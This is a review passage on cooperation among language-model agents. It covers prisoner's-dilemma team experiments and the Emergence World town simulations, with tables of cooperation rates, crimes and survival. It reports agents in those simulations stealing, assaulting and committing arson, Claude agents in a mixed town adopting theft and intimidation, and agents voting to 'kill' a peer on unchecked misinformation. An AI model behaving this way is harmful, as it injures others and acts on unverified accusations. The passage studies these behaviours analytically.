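Competition with outsiders may also lead to cooperation. One theory of human evolution holds that rivalry between groups and repeated meetings can together produce strong cooperation, even when neither does so alone. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested this with six copies of a small open model playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

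In one version, each agent played all five others and tried to maximise its own score. In another, the agents formed two teams of three, played only against the rival team and tried to maximise their team's score. In the combined version, they played both teammates and rivals, and tried to maximise both scores. The researchers ran each version five times per model and measured how often agents cooperated.

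| Model | Individuals | Teams, rivals only | Teams, rivals and teammates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Competition alone did not increase Qwen3's cooperation, and it reduced Phi-4's. Both models cooperated most in the combined version, mainly with their teammates. Cogito did not follow this pattern, and it also scored worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game.

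The rise among teammates is weak evidence of cooperation in a social dilemma, because the team goal removes most of the temptation to defect. Two teammates earn a total of 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. An agent that cares about the team's total should therefore cooperate whatever its teammate does, and its only reason to defect is its other goal, its personal score.

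Agents also cooperated more in the first round of the combined version, when they did not know who their opponent was. Phi-4 cooperated in the first round of 43% of matches, compared with 29% in each of the other versions. But two of an agent's five possible opponents were teammates, so cooperating with an unknown opponent had a 40% chance of helping the team. That chance could explain the increase even if agents were no more willing to help a rival.

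### Towns with votes and laws

The researchers supplied all these mechanisms. In Emergence World, a simulation that the company Emergence AI released in May 2026, agents could make their own rules. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five towns of ten agents each, which ran for 15 days. Agents had to earn energy to survive, and they could talk, trade, write in public, steal, punch and set buildings on fire. The initial rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the software did not prevent these acts.

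An agent at the town hall could propose a new rule, a transfer of resources or a penalty against another agent, including removal. A proposal passed with 70% of the vote. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The table combines the survival figures in the paper with the crime counts in Emergence AI's own report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. Crimes are completed punches, thefts and acts of arson.

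| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 in about four days | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of those votes were in favour. Yet Emergence AI reports that Claude agents in the mixed town took up theft and intimidation. The company suggests that they learned unsafe norms from the other agents. They may also have been retaliating or trying to survive among agents who stole from them. A model's behaviour among copies of itself was a poor guide to its behaviour among other models, as it also was in the climate game when a single Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents.

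The results are weaker evidence about whether voting and laws work, because no town ran without them. The Claude agents might have been just as peaceful without a town hall, and the Gemini agents also voted but committed the most crimes. A low crime count is also a poor measure of cooperation. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they all died within a week because they didn't take the actions they needed to survive.

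Emergence AI says it ran each set-up "several times" but doesn't give the number, and its figures come from one representative run of each. It says the broad results were consistent across runs and that it is not making causal claims about the models. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Verdict, it builds AI agents and systems for managing them in businesses, and its *Building verified autonomy for mission-critical enterprise systems* advertises such products. In its report on the towns, the company concludes that future autonomous systems need "formally verified safety architectures".

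A second simulation, in September 2026, ran seven towns for 16 days. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that the company exposed the agents to phishing attacks and misinformation. In one case, agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. The power to remove a troublemaker can thus be used against an agent that has done nothing wrong if voters cannot check an accusation. Barkley does not give the number of runs or the results for each model.

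### What the mechanisms would need in a larger group

Except for repetition, none of these experiments tested its mechanism with more than a dozen agents at once.

| Mechanism | What it requires | Most agents tested together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repetition | Partners that meet again, recognise each other and remember | 3 in CoopEval, 256 in Willis and colleagues' games |
| Reputation | Lasting identities and an accurate shared record | 12 |
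| Punishment | Knowing who defected, and power to impose a cost | 12 |
| Mediator | A trusted third party that can act for the players | 3 |
| Contract | Proof of what each player did, and enforced payments | 3 |
| Team competition | Known membership and a shared team goal | 6 |
| Votes and laws | One vote per agent, reliable evidence and enforcement | 10 |

Reputation depends on how many records an agent can check. A simple rule is to help partners who have helped others. Vallinder and Hughes cite the condition for this rule to deter agents who never give:

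*q* × *b* > *c*,

where *q* is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the donor. In their game the benefit is twice the cost, so donors would have to know the records of more than half the agents they meet. Twelve agents could manage this by watching each other, but thousands would need a shared register and identities that a cheat could not simply replace.

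Punishing a free-rider becomes less worthwhile for the punisher as the group grows. In the public goods game with *k* = 2, suppose an agent gives up one unit to punish a free-rider, who then contributes one unit in every later round. In a group of four, the punisher gets back half a unit per round and recovers that unit in two rounds. In a group of 1,000, it gets back 0.002 units per round and needs 500 rounds. Each agent would rather leave the punishing to someone else, so large groups of people often pay officials to do it.

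Contracts are harder to agree on in large groups if everyone must sign. If each agent independently has a 95% chance of accepting, three agents all sign 86% of the time, 64 agents do so 4% of the time, and 1,000 agents practically never do. A contract that took effect with fewer signatures would avoid this problem, but agents could then gain by staying out and leaving the others to contribute.
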